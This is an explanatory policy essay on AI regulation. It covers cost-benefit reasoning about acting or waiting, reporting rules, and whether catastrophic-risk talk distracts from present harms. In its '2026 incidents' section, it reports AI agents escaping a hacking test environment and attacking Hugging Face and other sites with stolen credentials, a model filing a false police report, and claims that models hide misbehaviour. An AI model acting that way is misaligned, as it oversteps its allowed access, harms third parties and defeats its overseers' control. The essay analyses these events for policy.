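Officials deciding whether to block a particular model have to rely on their current estimate of its danger, but legislators can often wait for a better estimate. Suppose a rule costs $1 billion to set up and nothing afterwards. There is a 10% chance that the danger is real. If it is, there is a 5% chance each year of a $100 billion disaster, which the rule would prevent. In a year, new evidence will show whether the danger is real, and the government will then adopt the rule if it is needed.

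Acting now wastes the $1 billion if the danger isn't real, so the expected waste is $900 million. Waiting avoids that waste but leaves the public exposed for a year, at an expected cost of 10% × 5% × $100 billion, or $500 million. That is less than the expected waste from acting now, so the government should wait.

If *r* is the probability that the danger is real, *h* the yearly chance of disaster if it is, *L* the loss and *K* the cost of the rule, acting now is better when

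*r* × *h* × *L* > (1 − *r*) × *K*

Small changes to these invented numbers can reverse the answer.

| Change to the example | Expected waste from acting now | Expected harm from waiting | Better choice |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0.9 billion | $0.5 billion | Wait |
| The danger has a 20% chance of being real | $0.8 billion | $1 billion | Act |
| The rule costs $100 million | $0.09 billion | $0.5 billion | Act |
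| The disaster would cost $1 trillion | $0.9 billion | $5 billion | Act |
| The disaster would cost $1 trillion and the measure costs $100 billion | $90 billion | $5 billion | Wait |

Someone can therefore support a cheap reporting rule today and oppose an expensive pause while holding the same beliefs about the danger. Waiting also makes sense only if it produces evidence. If ten years passed without any evidence, the expected harm in the original example, even counting only the first disaster, would be about $4 billion, four times the cost of the rule.

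Irreversible harm changes the calculation because nobody can correct the mistake afterwards. A country can recover from a $100 billion cyberattack and then pass the rule, but it can't recover from extinction or a permanent loss of control over AI. For those harms, *L* includes everything people would have had in later years. If *L* were $1,000 trillion, less than ten years of the world's economic output, the expected harm from waiting would be $10 billion even with *r* at 0.1% and *h* at 1%.

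Narayanan and Kapoor compare such reasoning to Pascal's wager, the argument that people should believe in God because even a tiny chance of eternal hell outweighs everything else. If *L* is large enough, the calculation justifies acting on almost no evidence. Acting can also do irreversible harm. Congress can repeal a reporting duty, but it may not be able to recover a technological lead or dismantle a surveillance system. So the risk of irreversible harm is a good reason to adopt reversible rules early, but a less clear reason to take drastic measures.

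### Rules that produce evidence

*Pitfalls of Evidence-Based AI Policy* (Casper, Krueger and Hadfield-Menell, 2025) argues that demanding strong proof before any regulation can prevent the proof from appearing. It distinguishes substantive regulation, which limits what developers may do with AI, from process regulation, which governs how they do it. In the food industry, banning an ingredient is substantive regulation, and requiring a nutrition label is process regulation. The paper argues that ignorance about AI risks can be a reason to postpone a ban, but that it is a reason to require reports now.

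The paper lists 15 goals for rules that would produce evidence. They include registering frontier models, assessing their risks independently, documenting computing power and shutdown procedures, reporting incidents and protecting whistleblowers. By the paper's count in February 2025, the United States had fully met one goal, by having a government AI institute.

Casper and colleagues give several reasons why the evidence won't simply arrive if everyone waits:

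- Companies publish selectively. When Microsoft's Bing Chat threatened users in 2023, the company fixed the problem but never published a report on what had gone wrong.
- Lawyers commonly advise companies not to write down dangers, because an opponent could use the documents in court.
- Some harms are hard to measure in a laboratory, and a long run without accidents can hide a serious danger.
- The industry that would face regulation pays for much of the research.

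They also compare some calls for more evidence to the tobacco and fossil fuel industries' efforts to delay regulation. Their examples include Newsom's veto of SB 1047 and a letter in which members of Congress said there was little scientific evidence that advanced models cause mass casualties. They criticise an article arguing for evidence-based AI policy, written by 17 academics, five of whom had undisclosed ties to for-profit companies.

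The disagreement with those academics is smaller than it sounds. They asked for a high standard of evidence only for "highly committal" policy, and they also called for a registry and incident reporting. Casper and colleagues mainly complain that the article gave regulators no particular role in either.

Critics who accept the argument for reporting can still object that the 15 duties, though each may be cheap, could together cost a lot, especially if independent evaluators are scarce. They can also argue that some of the duties are less neutral than they look. One would let courts compare a company's safety documents with its rivals', which could force every company to match the most cautious one. Critics can also reply that tobacco companies' misuse of doubt doesn't show that someone who doubts AI risk today is insincere.

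Casper and colleagues answer the worry about creeping regulation by saying that stricter rules would follow only if the new information persuaded lawmakers. But they don't say how much evidence would justify those rules. Their argument strongly supports laws like SB 53 but gives little support to a shutdown power or a pause.

### What the 2026 incidents showed

Much of the missing evidence of danger began to appear in July 2026. OpenAI was testing its agents' hacking ability in an isolated environment when they escaped and attacked Hugging Face. The agents used stolen credentials and a previously unknown software flaw, according to Associated Press' *California Sues OpenAI, Seeking Court-Ordered Changes After the Hugging Face Hack* (2026). California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, says the attack lasted more than two days and involved hundreds of agents, according to The Vanguard USA's *California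 AG Rob Bonta Sues OpenAI Over AI Agent Attacks*.

Other incidents soon came to light:

- OpenAI's agents had attacked the software service RubyGems two months before Hugging Face.
- OpenAI's models interacted with US government sites, including those of the Census Bureau and the financial regulator SEC. Keith (2026), in *FTC Opens Probe of AI Giants Anthropic, OpenAI Over Consumer Risks*, reports the company's statement that they reached only public information.
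- An Anthropic model sent Philadelphia police a false homicide report in July, which the company disclosed in October.
- Agents also attacked a German wiki, a gym booking site and an Australian government healthcare site, according to 80,000 Hours' *'Warning shots' for AI*.

These events make it much harder to call loss of control hypothetical. Agents left a test environment, worked together and broke into a real company, and their developer took several days to notice. Platformer's *A big week for AI denialism* reasonably dismisses some online claims that the attack was a marketing stunt, since the victim was OpenAI's partner and law enforcement became involved.

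People still disagree about what kind of failure it was. Andrew Ferguson, who chairs the FTC, said the logs showed AI systems following instructions rather than acting on their own, according to Infobae's *Directivos de Anthropic van a declarar en investigación sobre la seguridad* (2026). Bonta says OpenAI's models ignore instructions and hide their misbehaviour. These descriptions can both be partly right, because an agent told to pass a hacking test can try to do so by attacking a company nobody told it to attack. *The Hugging Face Incident Was a Governance Failure*, from the security company Recorded Future, emphasizes OpenAI's controls. Foundation for American Innovation's *OpenAI's Rogue Agents Are a Normal Accident* (2026) calls the incident a "normal accident", a sociological term for the accidents that complex systems eventually produce.

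Nobody died in the incidents, and 80,000 Hours accepts that none of them caused significant damage. Mowshowitz points out that the Hugging Face attack would not have met a threshold of 50 casualties or $1 billion in damage. Regulators would learn nothing from a near miss under a law that applies only above such a threshold. But the attack doesn't show that AI systems can cause mass deaths, resist a determined effort to shut them down or pursue their own plans for months.

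Bonta's office counts at least 80 incidents at OpenAI. If each had carried a 3.7% chance of a mass-casualty disaster, there would still have been a 5% chance that none of the 80 led to one, so the absence of a disaster so far can't rule out a risk of a few per cent per incident. Even at a risk of 1%, another 80 incidents would carry a 55% chance of at least one disaster. The true risk may be far lower, and the calculation assumes that all the incidents are independent and equally dangerous.

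More incidents may not bring LeCun and Yampolskiy closer together. Koçak and colleagues studied a single podcast and found that the two agree about what AI can do now but disagree about how quickly it will improve and whether people can recover from failures. This disagreement helps explain why the same attack can confirm both views. An optimist can point out that Hugging Face recovered, while a pessimist can answer that more capable agents would have done more damage.

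### Regulating uses instead of models

People who argue that existing law is enough often prefer, as Howard does, to regulate how people use AI. An employer who discriminates breaks the law whether a manager or a computer chose the applicants. A banking regulator already understands loans and can act without estimating the chance of human extinction. This approach also leaves harmless uses of the same model free of new rules.

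Martin Casado of the investment firm Andreessen Horowitz argued in 2024 that governments should leave the existing system only once they understand the marginal risks of AI. Asad Ramzanali told Congress that AI harms sometimes violate existing laws and sometimes require new ones (*Testimony of Asad Ramzanali*, 2025).

Regulating uses of AI misses internal tests like the one that led to the Hugging Face attack. It can also be inefficient when one flaw in a model affects thousands of businesses, since the developer could fix it once. The approach works best when the harm is specific to an industry that a regulator already oversees.

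Four bodies of law could apply to frontier AI without any new statute.

| Law | Where it works well | Where it works badly |
|---|---|---|
| Liability | A company's carelessness injures an identifiable victim | The damage is larger than the company can pay |
| Consumer protection | A company makes false safety claims | A company is honest about a dangerous project |
| Computer crime | A person uses AI to break into a system | An agent breaks in and no person intended it |
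| Antitrust | Rivals merge or agree to limit competition | One company takes a dangerous risk alone |

The main federal computer-crime statute generally applies only when someone intentionally accesses a computer without permission, and prosecutors would struggle to show that an OpenAI employee intended the attack on Hugging Face. A negligence claim by Hugging Face wouldn't require proof of that intent.

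Antitrust is the existing law most relevant to the proposed slowdown. In *Congressional Democrats in Hysterics About Saving the World From AI*, published in the left-leaning magazine *The American Prospect*, Wimbish and Dayen (2026) asked why Congress was panicking when it could use existing laws. They described the biggest companies' plan to coordinate as a cartel in the making, and suggested that the companies' heavy spending might be the real reason they want to slow down. Antitrust law normally bars competitors from agreeing to restrict what they produce, so their cartel objection to a private pact is a serious one. But the companies' finances don't determine whether the danger is real, and antitrust law could also block a useful safety agreement.

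### The FTC inquiry

The FTC can act against unfair or deceptive business practices. In 2023 two former FTC officials argued that the agency could already use its powers against AI companies, according to AI Now Institute's *Experts say AI poses extinction level of risk*. AI Now Institute's *AI could disrupt the election* reports that one of them, Sarah Myers West, has warned that many agencies need more money and face court challenges to their authority.

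On 30 September 2026 the agency confirmed an industry-wide inquiry that includes OpenAI, Anthropic and the evaluator METR. On 14 October it sent OpenAI and Anthropic demands for information of more than 50 pages each, as Curi (2026) first reported in *Scoop*. It wanted documents on safety incidents, safeguards, marketing and privacy. On 26 October it demanded testimony from Anthropic executives. By early November it had announced no formal action against either company, and an inquiry doesn't mean that anyone broke the law.

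The inquiry can uncover facts that companies haven't published, which addresses part of the argument by Casper and colleagues. Anthropic told investors that the inquiry could lead to substantial costs and changes in how it designs its models. To win a case, though, the FTC would have to show deception or connect the companies' conduct to consumer injury, which is easier to do for a misleading safety claim than for a secret test that goes wrong.

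### The states' suits against OpenAI

On 14 October the attorneys general of Iowa, Kansas, Nebraska, West Virginia, Arkansas, Arizona, Idaho and Montana sued OpenAI in their own states' courts. They accuse the company of breaking consumer protection laws by marketing ChatGPT as safe while it gave dangerous medical advice and encouraged self-harm and violence. They also claim the company created a public nuisance, a legal term for conduct that endangers the community, according to The Free Press Journal's *Eight US States Sue OpenAI, Say ChatGPT Is 'Hurting Kids'*. OpenAI says it has built protections for children into ChatGPT.

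Most of the allegations concern everyday harms, but Engadget's *Iowa, Nebraska and six other states are suing OpenAI for endangering children* reports that Iowa and Nebraska also cite the Hugging Face attack. News reports differ on who wants to restrict future models. TheWrap's *OpenAI Sued by 8 States Over ChatGPT Safety Concerns* reports that Arkansas wants limits on advanced testing and self-improving models, while The Free Press Journal attributes the demand for limits on self-improving models to the states in general.

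Other plaintiffs have asked for similar orders. Florida, which had sued in June, asked a court in September to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan's *Stop calling it safe* (2026). California sued OpenAI on 16 November over the Hugging Face attack itself. It wants a judge to order the company to change its practices and give up the profits from them. OpenAI replied that every major lab has the same problem and that it has published detailed reports and strengthened its safeguards. Days earlier, the consumer group Public Citizen and other nonprofits had asked a court to halt development at four companies, according to Sostav's *Власти Калифорнии подали иск против OpenAI из-за рисков для общественной безопасности*.

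A judge could therefore use existing law to intervene before a catastrophe. But the judge would have to decide which safeguards are adequate without a statute that defines them, and courts in different states could reach different conclusions. An order to stop testing would also restrict OpenAI far more than SB 53 does, so critics who prefer existing law because they expect it to be milder may end up with stricter limits.

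Lawsuits can produce evidence too, though slowly. Bonta says OpenAI answered his subpoenas with blog posts, public information and a few dozen redacted messages.

### When damages can't cover the harm

The threat of paying damages gives a company a reason to be careful, but only up to the amount it can pay. Suppose a test has a 1% chance of causing $1 trillion in damage, and the company has $100 billion. Society's expected loss is $10 billion, but the company's is at most $1 billion. If a $2 billion safeguard would remove the danger, society should want it, but a company that considered only its own finances would refuse. Compulsory insurance would narrow the gap, up to the amount insurers were willing to cover.

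Damages work much better for smaller harms that happen often, because courts can identify the victims and companies learn from earlier cases. They are little help when nobody can trace a harm to its source, as when a stranger removes the safeguards from an open-weight model and uses it to attack a hospital. Like American safety laws, they have limited effect on developers abroad.

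## The argument that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms

Many critics of AI safety think that headlines, grants and hearings about human extinction usually take attention and money away from people whom AI already harms. A 2023 editorial in *Nature* was titled "Stop talking about tomorrow's AI doomsday when AI poses risks today." Britain's House of Lords has also warned that exaggerated fears of apocalypse must not distract policymakers, according to *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition*. Iowa and Nebraska, two of the states suing OpenAI, raise both kinds of concern, complaining about harm to children and the Hugging Face attack.

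The distraction argument has four premises:

- Attention, money and political time are limited.
- Warnings about catastrophe take a large share of them.
- Present harms get less as a result.
- The loss is unjustified.

Attention is limited on any given day, but the total can grow over the years. Suppose newspapers print 100 articles about AI in one year, 60 of them about present harms, and 300 the next year, 120 of them about present harms. The share about present harms has fallen from 60% to 40%, but the number of those articles has doubled. A falling share therefore doesn't show that present harms are getting less attention.

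It is also unclear whether experts worry most about catastrophe. In *Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (2026), a survey of 272 experts, each expert chose the three risks out of 24 that worried them most for 2025 to 2030. Weapons and cyberattacks were chosen by 26.8% of experts, the centralisation of power by 23.5% and disinformation by 22.1%, compared with the 12.5% expected for each risk if the choices were random. The top three therefore include both catastrophic risks and present harms.

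People who make the distraction argument disagree about what present harms lose, and each version needs its own evidence.

| What present harms lose | The claim | Where to look for evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Public concern | People who hear about extinction worry less about bias, fraud or jobs | Experiments and surveys |
| Research money | Funders and students choose future dangers over present ones | Grants and careers |
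| Legislative time | Lawmakers deal with catastrophe instead of everyday harms | Hearings, reports and bills |
| Blame on companies | People blame a runaway machine instead of the company that built it | Lawsuits and investigations |

### Hoes and Gilardi's experiments

The best evidence on whether catastrophic risk distracts from present harms is about public concern. For *Existential risk narratives about AI do not distract from its immediate harms*, Hoes and Gilardi (2025) ran three online experiments with 10,800 people: 3,000 Americans in February 2024, 1,500 Americans and 1,500 Britons in May, and 4,800 Americans in June. They balanced the samples for gender and political ideology, and nobody took part twice.

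Three treatment groups each read five headlines with short opening texts, one group about AI's existential risks, another about its immediate risks and the third about its benefits. A control group read nothing. To keep the writing consistent, Hoes and Gilardi had ChatGPT rewrite real news items in the style of the *New York Times*.

Participants then rated how capable AI is of causing each kind of outcome, how likely the outcome was within ten years, and how significant its impact would be if it happened. The table shows how reading about existential risk changed these ratings. The figures in brackets are p-values, which measure how easily chance alone could produce such a result. Hoes and Gilardi adjusted the p-values to account for testing many hypotheses. By convention, a value below 0.05 counts as significant.

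| Rating | Study 1 | Study 2 | Study 3 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Capability to cause existential harm, 1–5 scale | +0.28 (under 0.01) | – | +0.25 (0.01) |
| Capability to cause existential harm, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.31 (0.25) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm, 1–5 scale | +0.18 (under 0.01) | – | +0.12 (0.22) |
| Capability to cause immediate harm, 1–10 scale | – | – | +0.14 (0.56) |
| Likelihood of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | – | +0.36 (0.37) | +0.07 (0.71) |
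| Impact of immediate harm, 1–10 scale | – | −0.42 (0.051) | +0.11 (0.67) |

Reading headlines about extinction made participants think AI was more capable of causing it. Six of the seven results for immediate harms also went up, though only one increase was significant. Those ratings should have fallen if the headlines had distracted participants from immediate harms. In Study 3, participants also thought AI was more capable of causing immediate harms than existential ones, and that immediate harms were more likely.

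The drop of 0.42 in Study 2 is the exception, and it narrowly missed the usual cutoff for statistical significance. Study 3 was designed partly to check such results. It had more participants, and each rated every statement, while participants in Study 2 rated one statement of each kind. A calculation from Study 3's unadjusted p-value of 0.45 suggests that a drop of more than about 0.2 points is unlikely, so any effect on perceived impact is probably small.

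The impact question may also be a poor measure. People rated the impact of existential risks about the same as that of immediate risks, which is odd if they took "existential" to mean the end of humanity. Hoes and Gilardi acknowledge that the wording of the capability question mixes how likely a harm is with how bad it would be.

The experiments are good evidence that a few alarming headlines don't make people care less about bias or job losses. They are much weaker evidence about the effects of years of coverage, or of editors running a story on extinction instead of one on biased hiring. They also took place two years before AI agents attacked Hugging Face, and people may react differently to warnings that seem less hypothetical.

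Survey participants can rate both dangers nine out of ten, but institutions have to divide limited time and money between them. A committee with one free morning can hold only one hearing, and a foundation can spend each dollar only once. The experiments do give some reason to doubt that public opinion would lead institutions to neglect present harms. If voters stay just as worried about those harms, politicians have no electoral reason to stop addressing them.

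No replication or contrary experiment appears to have been influential so far. In *Anthropomorphism in the age of Large Language Models*, Freire, Nahon and colleagues (2026) still describe the distraction claim as contested, and also think the experiments do not settle what happens to funding, political agendas and regulators' attention.

### Hearings and state reports

If concern about catastrophic risk had come to dominate state politics, it should show up in the reports that states commission on AI. *Regulating AI* (Migineishvili, Thakur and colleagues, 2026) examined all 18 reports that state AI committees had published, counted every risk mentioned, however briefly, and compared the results with 65 documents from the research literature.

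| Risk | State reports that mention it | Research documents that mention it |
|---|---|---|
| Discrimination and toxic content | 61% | 70% |
| Misinformation | 44% | 46% |
| Cyberattacks, weapons and mass harm | 13% | 57% |
| AI pursuing its own goals | None | 48% |

These reports mention catastrophic risk less often than present harms. But most of them date from 2023 to 2025, before the first state law on frontier AI took effect, and the number of mentions doesn't show how much work went into each subject.

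Enthusiasm for AI may distract from present harms more than fear of it does. Migineishvili and colleagues also scored how thoroughly each report discussed benefits and risks in nine areas. For government services, benefits got 30 of a possible 36 points and risks got 21. For agriculture, no report mentioned any risk.

In *Shared (Mis)Understandings and the Governance of AI*, Leach (2026) analysed six hearings on AI that a US Senate subcommittee held in 2023 and 2024. Senators and witnesses, many of them from technology companies, kept returning to three ideas: that AI will bring tremendous benefits, that nobody can stop it, and that American companies must lead it. Leach argues that these ideas pushed aside harms such as scams, discrimination and pollution.

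The hearings give the distraction argument some support. Stuart Russell, a computer scientist who warns about losing control of AI, told senators that human-level AI could be worth at least $14 quadrillion. People who think AI could be powerful enough to end civilisation often also think it could make everyone rich, so their testimony can feed the hype that critics complain about. But two of the six hearings dealt with journalism and election deepfakes, both present problems. Warnings of catastrophe also don't seem to have led to much action to prevent it. Senator Richard Blumenthal thought superhuman AI might be only a couple of years away, but he didn't expect anyone to pause its development.

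### Which bills become law

The legislative record is harder to interpret. California State Senate's *Trump's AI Order Provokes Pushback from California Officials and Consumer Advocates* cites a Stanford count showing that California passed 42 AI laws in ten years, more than any other state. In 2024 Newsom signed bills on deepfakes and vetoed SB 1047, the main bill on catastrophic risk, which is the opposite of what the distraction argument predicts.

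Since then some cases have fitted it better:

- In autumn 2025 Newsom signed SB 53 but vetoed a bill on employers' use of AI to fire or discipline workers, as CalMatters (2026) notes. In May 2026 he issued an order on AI and jobs, which the head of the California Labor Federation welcomed but called insufficient because it mainly asks for study.
- In May 2026 Colorado replaced its law against algorithmic discrimination with a weaker one. Two months later Illinois adopted the country's strictest law on frontier AI.
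- The EU postponed its duties for AI in hiring and education but kept its duties for the most capable general-purpose models.

In each case the rule about everyday harms was set back while a rule for frontier developers went ahead. A simpler explanation than distraction is that rules about everyday harms face more opponents. A law on hiring software affects thousands of employers, who all have a reason to fight it, while a law on frontier models affects a handful of companies, some of which support it. The same pattern could therefore have appeared without any discussion of extinction.

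A weaker version of the argument also fits these cases. Politicians who want to look tough on AI may choose the law that offends the fewest businesses, and then feel they have dealt with the subject. Testing this would mean finding out whether legislators who vote for frontier laws later become less willing to vote for rules on everyday harms. California's record in 2026 is some evidence against it, since Newsom also signed a law on children's chatbots and, in March, an executive order on AI. Governor of California's *As Trump rolls back protections, Governor Newsom signs first-of-its-kind executive order* (2026) presents the order as strengthening protections.

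### Research money

There is less evidence on research money. In *Examining Popular Arguments Against AI Existential Risk*, Swoboda, Uuk and colleagues (2025) consider the claim that talk of existential risk attracts investment to AI companies. Funding for generative AI rose nearly eightfold in a year, to $25.2 billion, while such talk was spreading, but they think the success of ChatGPT explains both trends better.

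The paper also cites a 2023 review by Erich Grunewald, which found that AI ethics organisations kept their funding and that public interest in their subject, measured by Google searches, held steady or grew. This is some evidence against displacement, but funding can hold steady and still be lower than it would have been. If a foundation would have doubled its grants for research on bias but spent the extra money on existential risk instead, the bias researchers' budget would look stable. One of the paper's seven authors works for the Future of Life Institute, which organised the 2023 open letter calling for a six-month pause, so he has a stake in the answer.

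Whether funding for catastrophic risk takes money away from work on present harms also depends on the donor. One who cares only about human extinction might otherwise have funded work on asteroids, not on biased hiring. The two fields compete more directly for people, because a computer scientist choosing between them can take only one job. *Views on AI aren't binary — they're plural* (Bristow, Thorburn and Acosta-Navas, 2024) reports that critics think the existential-risk side has been better at recruiting students and placing sympathetic people in influential jobs, and that some people on that side dispute the imbalance.

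### Who gets the blame

Timnit Gebru, a computer scientist who co-led Google's AI ethics team until the company forced her out, argues that imagining AI as sentient draws attention away from the people responsible for it. She told TIME that many people want to imagine a sentient machine with no humans involved, as part of an effort "to hide what's going on". The people hidden, in her view, include the poorly paid workers who help build AI systems, many of them in poorer countries. If people think of AI as a mind with its own plans, they may forget to ask who chose the training data and who paid the workers.

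The worry that catastrophic risk distracts from present harms was reasonable when applied to essays on future superintelligence. But the Hugging Face attack, a loss-of-control event, brought more scrutiny of OpenAI. California sued the company, senators and the FTC opened inquiries, and the dispute soon turned to OpenAI's own controls. The scrutiny didn't extend to wages and working conditions, though, so Gebru's narrower complaint about hidden labour still holds.

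### When a loss would be justified

Even if concern about catastrophic risk takes attention from present harms, that is bad only if the attention would have done more good there. *Humanity in the Age of AI* (2025) takes the strong view that existential risk is "speculative ideology" while job losses, bias and concentrated computing power require action now. It relies on data up to 2025, which predate the incidents that make loss of control look less speculative.

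In *Big Bang, Low Bar* (2023), the philosopher Huw Price argues against the *Nature* editorial using a rule of risk management: the worse a possible disaster, the less likely it has to be before anyone may ignore it. Commercial aviation has roughly one serious accident per 10 million flights, and Price thinks a danger to the whole species should have to meet at least that standard. He also asks why people can't care about both kinds of risk. Price is defending his own field, as a former academic director of a Cambridge centre for the study of existential risk, but the rule is sound.

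However, the rule shows only that catastrophic risk deserves some attention, not how much. The value of an extra dollar depends on how much has already been spent on the same problem. Suppose the first $1 million of research lowers the chance of a $10 trillion disaster by one in a million, which is worth $10 million. The next $1 million lowers it by only one in ten million, which is worth $1 million. If spending $1 million on testing hiring software prevents $3 million of harm, the first million should go to research on the disaster and the second to testing the software. Two people can therefore agree that extinction would be far worse than biased hiring and still disagree about where the next dollar should go.

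### Who chose the priorities

A related criticism is that a small and unusual group decided which dangers count as "AI safety". Gebru and the philosopher Émile P. Torres made the harshest version of it in a 2024 paper, which Gebru's research institute, DAIR, introduces on its website in *The TESCREAL Bundle*. TESCREAL stands for transhumanism, extropianism, singularitarianism, rationalism, cosmism, effective altruism and longtermism. These overlapping movements share an interest in how technology could transform humanity and its distant future.

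Gebru and Torres argue that:

1. These ideologies motivate much of the effort to build artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can do almost any intellectual task.
2. The ideologies have their roots in the Anglo-American eugenics movement of the twentieth century.
3. Eugenicists' racism, sexism and contempt for disabled people remain widespread among those trying to build AGI.
4. The resulting systems harm marginalised groups and centralise power, while talk of "safety" helps their makers avoid accountability.

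They conclude that researchers should build systems for defined tasks, for which people can develop safety protocols, instead of trying to build AGI.

Seth Lazar, a philosopher, and Alondra Nelson, a former White House science adviser, made a milder criticism in *AI safety on whose terms?*, a 2023 editorial in *Science*. They thought technical experts alone shouldn't decide which risks count and whose values an AI system should follow. Critics from poorer countries raise the same concern. *How could the United Nations Global Digital Compact prevent cultural imposition* accuses wealthy countries of worrying about future suffering while ignoring present suffering, and cites disinformation in Kenya.

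Others object to how the group gained influence in government. In October 2023 *Politico* reported on a "billionaire-backed network of AI advisers" in Washington. Much of the money came from Open Philanthropy, a foundation with close ties to effective altruism, a movement that tries to find the most effective ways of doing good. Few members of Congress have staff who understand machine learning, so an office that accepts a subsidised adviser may also adopt that adviser's priorities on AI. Supporters can answer that the advisers add to the office's working hours and that technology companies also spend heavily on lobbying. Neither answer fully deals with the problem, because an adviser who spends all of those hours on bioweapons doesn't help the office address biased hiring.

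### Origin and truth

The obvious reply to Gebru and Torres is that a claim can be true whatever the beliefs of the people who first made it. The history of eugenics, for example, can't help establish whether an agent broke into Hugging Face. Price makes a similar point about the *Nature* editorial, which suggested that fear of AI suits technology companies. He compares attacks on motive to noise, which good institutions filter out "unless it bears on the credibility of the advice".

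That exception matters a lot when outsiders can't check a claim. Most people have to rely on experts' judgment about superintelligence. If those experts come from one social circle, their agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because people who read the same books and attend the same meetings may all share one mistake.

Origins matter even more for setting priorities. Experiments cannot settle how a legislator should weigh a 1% chance of a pandemic against the certainty that thousands of people will unfairly lose out on jobs. That choice depends partly on values, and the people who bear the harm have a claim to take part in it. The reply that a claim's origin does not determine its truth therefore doesn't answer Lazar and Nelson's question, though it mostly answers the attempt to discredit existential risk by its history.

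Bristow and colleagues use the philosopher John Rawls's distinction between a *concept*, which is a general idea such as justice, and a *conception*, which is one detailed account of it. Someone can accept the concept of AI safety and reject a conception in which humanity's destiny is to build AGI. The practical conclusion also depends little on ideology. Gebru and Torres don't want anyone to build an all-purpose AI system, and neither does the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which belongs to the intellectual tradition they criticise.

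### EFF's response to Newsom's order

The Electronic Frontier Foundation took a moderate version of this position in its response to Newsom's September order. The response put biased hiring algorithms ahead of "sci-fi scenarios" about rogue superintelligence, but Alajaji and colleagues also acknowledged the "real anxiety" that Californians feel about AI.

The claim that present harms should take priority doesn't depend on whether attention to catastrophic risk displaces work on them. A person can think biased hiring is the more urgent problem without believing that the order made it harder to solve. EFF welcomed the order, which suggests that it saw a chance to widen the debate.

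The phrase "sci-fi scenarios" was a little out of date by then, since the Hugging Face attack had happened two months earlier. But EFF's comparison is still reasonable if it is about the damage done so far. Hugging Face recovered, while a biased hiring program can turn away qualified people every day without anyone noticing.

The order also offered EFF more than its headline about a kill switch suggested, because it sped up a state registry that auditors who test hiring software could join. But the changes to state law that it asked experts to consider all concerned frontier models.

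### Measures that serve both aims

Several rules would help with both present harms and catastrophic risk, and such rules should be hard to find if the two concerns really competed. Bristow and colleagues list policies that people from both groups have supported, including EU rules for general-purpose AI, restrictions on deepfakes and legal protection for independent researchers who test AI systems. The table gives four more.

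| Measure | Use against catastrophe | Use against everyday harms | What the law has to get right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Incident reports | An agent escapes from a test | A chatbot encourages a child to hurt himself | The definition of an incident |
| Audits | Checking whether a developer follows its safety plan | Checking whether hiring software favours men | Which systems auditors must examine |
| Whistleblower protection | An engineer reports a hidden test result | An engineer reports that managers ignored evidence of bias | Which dangers employees may report |
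| Liability | A careless test damages another company | Bad medical advice injures a customer | What a victim has to prove |

California's SB 53 provides for incident reports and whistleblower protection, but mainly for catastrophic risk. A developer doesn't have to tell the state's emergency office that its chatbot encouraged a teenager's suicide, because SB 53 doesn't count that as a critical safety incident. Another California law covers children's chatbots. The legislature could have used one reporting system for both kinds of harm, and critics can fairly say that its choice left everyday harms out.

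A broad definition has drawbacks too. If an office receives 20 reports a year about escaped agents and 20,000 about bad advice, its staff may miss an urgent report. The state could avoid this by using one reporting system with two queues that have different deadlines.

Audits can put catastrophic risks and present harms in real competition, because good auditors are scarce. Someone who spends a month testing whether a model can help design a virus can't spend the same month testing loan software. But the two jobs require different skills, so the competition is limited. A biologist probably wouldn't have audited the loan software anyway. Liability creates the least conflict of the four, because courts can hear a family's claim about a chatbot and a company's claim about a break-in under the same general negligence rules.

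Advocacy groups also work on both catastrophic risk and present harms. Economic Security California Action co-sponsored major AI safety legislation in 2025. When Trump issued his order against state AI laws that December, the group objected that the order threatened safety and transparency rules as well as rules against algorithms that help companies keep prices high (*Trump's Executive Order Hands AI's Future to Big Tech Billionaires*, 2025).

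### Measures that serve only one

Compute thresholds do little to prevent everyday harms. A program that ranks job applicants may need less than a millionth of the computing in SB 53's threshold, and it can still treat thousands of people unfairly. A law with such a threshold exempts almost all the small systems that make decisions about jobs, loans and housing, unless they run on a frontier model. Even for those that do, the law doesn't address whether the decisions are fair.

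Lowering the compute threshold wouldn't solve this, because it would make the developers of small programs write plans about biological weapons without requiring them to test for discrimination. R Street Institute's *California's AI Contradiction*, which criticises one of Newsom's 2026 orders, objects to applying one standard to every system. A tool that summarises meeting notes doesn't need the same scrutiny as one that predicts crime. Everyday harms therefore mostly need rules based on what a system does, while the compute threshold should be kept for dangers that come from a model's general abilities.

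The two aims can also conflict inside a company, where a safety team with a fixed budget would have to choose between them. Swoboda and colleagues give the example of removing racist or abusive material from training data. This may make a chatbot less offensive now, but on some accounts of existential risk it would do nothing to stop a future system from escaping control.

Regulating catastrophic risk would conflict most clearly with protecting people from present harms if Congress traded one for the other, for example by passing strict federal duties on catastrophic risk in exchange for preempting state laws on hiring, privacy and chatbots. The FRONTIER Act doesn't make that trade, because its preemption clause covers only developers' duties on catastrophic risk. A broader clause could still be added during negotiations.

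## How the public debate moved from extinction to jobs, children and data centres

In May 2023, hundreds of AI researchers and executives signed a one-sentence statement that put the risk of extinction from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war. By the November 2026 midterm elections, American voters were hearing much more about electricity bills than about extinction. Campaigns and outside groups spent $173 million on ads about data centres in the general election, according to *Data centers fuel $173 million midterm ad war* (Otterbein and Thompson, 2026).

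Debates often change like this once legislators start considering new laws. Most voters can't judge whether a future model might escape its developer's control, but they can see what they pay for electricity. Legislators also prefer to address harms with identifiable victims. They can point to a family whose child a chatbot harmed and later claim credit for a law that protects other children, but it is much harder to claim credit for preventing a catastrophe.

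Coalitions also need grievances that people share for different reasons. Michael Franz of the Wesleyan Media Project, which tracks political ads, said in NPR's *Voters are fed up with data centers* (2026) that data centres let Democrats talk about the environment and Republicans oppose big corporations. But people who share a grievance may want different laws. Hot Air's *The Two Trillion Dollar Question* (2026) quotes *The Atlantic*'s Rogé Karma, who thinks Democrats "don't even agree on what problems need to be solved". Some wanted data centres to pay for their own electricity, while others wanted local approval, an end to tax breaks or a moratorium.

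Ynet (2026), an Israeli news site, summarises a *Politico* investigation which found that safety campaigners succeeded by translating the fear of extinction into concerns about lost jobs, children's safety and data centres. Campaigners who changed their message in this way can still fear extinction most. The public's views, however, did change in 2026. *Chatbot Curious, Data Center Skeptical* (Boudreau, 2026) reports that opinions of AI had become much less favourable since December.

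| What changed | Where to look for it | What happened by late 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Message | Ads and speeches | Data centres and bills became common themes |
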